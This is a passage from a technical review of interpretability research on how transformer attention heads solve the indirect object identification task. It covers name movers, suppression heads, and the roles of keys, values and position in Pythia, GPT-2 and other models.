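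*Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) uses a similar exchange to classify heads. A head is positional if its attention scores stay with the positions when tokens are swapped, and symbolic if the scores move with the tokens' vectors. By this definition, a head that attends to keys containing the label "second name" is symbolic, even though the label describes a place in the order. A name mover classed as symbolic could therefore still select names by their order.

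Many newer models also share keys and values between heads. In the smallest Qwen2.5 model that *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) tested on IOI, 14 query heads share two sets of keys and values. Overwriting a shared key at "Mary" affects seven heads, so testing one name mover alone requires giving that head its own altered copy of the key.

### IOI in Pythia

The most detailed evidence from rotary models comes from Pythia, a family of models with checkpoints saved throughout training. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied IOI in Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They found name movers that depend on S-inhibition heads, which depend on induction heads and, in all but the smallest model, on duplicate token heads. Individual heads gained and lost these roles during training, but the circuit's steps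 stayed much the same.

Tigges and colleagues also checked the position signal. When they removed position information from the S-inhibition heads' output and kept the token information, the logit difference fell and the name movers attended less to IO and more to S. The relay therefore carries position information even in models that add no position vector at the input. In the 160M model, which has no duplicate token heads in its circuit, this information likely comes from the induction heads, which could convey the order through the word after S1. They didn't test which kind of position information the signal contains.

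Their search for circuits couldn't detect anything at the early names, because its counterfactual prompts changed only the name at S2.

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, intervened at the early names in the fully trained 160M model. They replaced the residual stream at one position, in layers 3 to 5, with random vectors of the same length. Without the intervention, the logit difference was 3.79.

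| Position replaced | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| IO | −9.06 |
| S1 | +2.08 |
| S1+1 | −4.45 |
| S2 | −4.13 |

Destroying what the model stored at "Mary" does the most damage, and destroying what it stored at the first "John" helps, as expected if later heads copy names from these positions. By layer 3, the previous token heads may already have moved what the relay needs from S1 to S1+1. Dahiya and Blondin included S1+1 as a control, but it mattered about as much as S2, which fits a model that relies on induction heads. But replacing the whole stream changes keys and values together, so this experiment can't separate their effects.

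### A direct test of the values

Another of their experiments does isolate the values. Early in training, Pythia models temporarily rank the wrong name higher. At step 2,000, the 160M model ranked IO above S on only 31.7% of prompts. Dahiya and Blondin identified heads that contributed to this error, then replaced only those heads' values at S1 with values from a prompt that had the IO name there. The rest of the prompt stayed the same, including the name at S2.

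The heads' contribution followed the new name. The correct name's score, relative to the higher-scoring of the repeated name and an unrelated name, rose by 0.97 in the official 160M model, 0.60 in the 410M model and 0.21 in the 1B model. This is direct evidence that the value at an early name carries that name's identity to the output, but it comes from immature models and from heads chosen because they make the answer worse.

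The models recover as another kind of head develops. In the trained 160M model, head 8.9 directly lowers the repeated name's score and places 93% of its attention on S2. That share was less than 1% at step 2,000 and 85% at step 3,000. Putting the trained head into the step-2,000 model raised the logit difference from −0.75 to 0.85. Similar transplants in the other two model sizes also reversed the average preference.

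Replacing head 8.9's output in the trained model with an average lowers the logit difference by 2.66. The corresponding heads in the 410M and 1B models account for 1.76 and 1.59. This effect does not depend on information from the early names' keys, because the head reads "John" at S2 and lowers its logit. Head 19.1 in GPT-2 medium does the same. Tigges and colleagues found that Pythia's copy suppression heads help by lowering the wrong name's logit, whereas those in GPT-2 small lower the right name's. The account of name movers selecting between two early keys may therefore explain less of the answer in these models.

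The evidence from other model families is coarser. In OLMo-1B, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the stream at S2 with one from a prompt without a repetition, which lowered the logit difference by 5.14. So S2 matters there too, but the experiment doesn't identify which heads are involved. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) states that different model families solve IOI with different main attention patterns. Tigges and colleagues studied only one family, so their finding of a stable algorithm doesn't rule this out.

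### Scoring keys and values by position

Automated circuit searches often sum a connection's effects over all token positions. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) showed in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that this can mislead, because a connection that helps at S2 and hurts at END may have a total close to zero. On IOI in GPT-2 small, allowing such cancellation changed 17.1% of the top 1% of connections, compared with 3.9% when only the prompts differed.

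Their method scores each position separately and treats a head's query, key and value as separate connections. It can therefore estimate separately how much the key and the value at "Mary" matter to a name mover at END. The resulting circuits matched the model's predictions with far fewer connections than circuits that ignore position.

The IOI analysis, however, used three-name prompts, which can't reveal place information in the keys. The method also requires the labelled parts of a prompt to come in the same order every time. Researchers therefore couldn't analyse IO-first and S-first prompts together using labels such as "IO" and "S1", but they could using "first name" and "second name".

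The researchers also applied the method to Llama-3-8B, a much larger model that uses rotary position embeddings. In that model, position labels proposed by a language model gave slightly better circuits than the human labels based on GPT-2 small, so the human labels may not be the best way to divide the prompt in every model.

### A model that needs no relay

The tiny models that Adhikari trained solve a version of IOI with almost none of these mechanisms. Each sequence is a start token, two names, one of those names again, and a marker where the model answers. In the one-layer model with two heads and no MLPs, one head adds the first two names together. The other writes roughly the right name minus the wrong one, so the wrong name cancels when the heads' outputs are summed.

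Such a model can't relay anything from S2 to its query, because it has only one layer. The query at the marker is the same in every sequence, so the ratio of a head's attention to two given early names doesn't depend on which one recurs. But the repeated name always appears in the same position, so a head can subtract whichever name is there without detecting a repetition. This is closer to what the suppressing heads do in Pythia than to what the name movers do in GPT-2 small.

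Position still matters. Without position embeddings, the same architecture reached only about 70% accuracy.

Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each, then removed the first layer's output from the second head's query, key and value inputs, one at a time. Accuracy fell by about 100% for the query, 93% for the value and 27% for the key. These results suggest that the first layer acts mainly through queries and values, although the paper's abstract stresses interactions between queries and keys. The importance of queries matches GPT-2 small, where information about the repetition also reaches the final heads mainly through their queries.

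### What other models show about keys and values

The table lists the main findings about keys and values that have some support outside GPT-2 small. Lee and colleagues' experiment on objects in boxes, described earlier, is the only one that changed part of a key.

| Finding | Evidence outside GPT-2 small | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| The value at an early name carries its identity | Dahiya and Blondin: three sizes of Pythia | Early in training, at S1 only |
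| Heads at the end read news of a repetition through their values | Merullo and colleagues: GPT-2 medium, coloured objects | A different task from IOI |
| The relay carries information about place | Tigges and colleagues: Pythia, 160M to 2.8B | Type of place unknown |
| Keys contain both a word and a place, and heads use both | Lee and colleagues: Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B | A different task, measured by attention |

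None of these experiments isolates place information in the name movers' keys when a rotary model performs IOI. In Pythia, researchers could exchange the two names' keys and values before rotation to measure the effect of distance. They could then copy in keys from a prompt with the names in the other order, matched by name and rotated to their original positions, to test whether the keys also store a label for "first" or "second".
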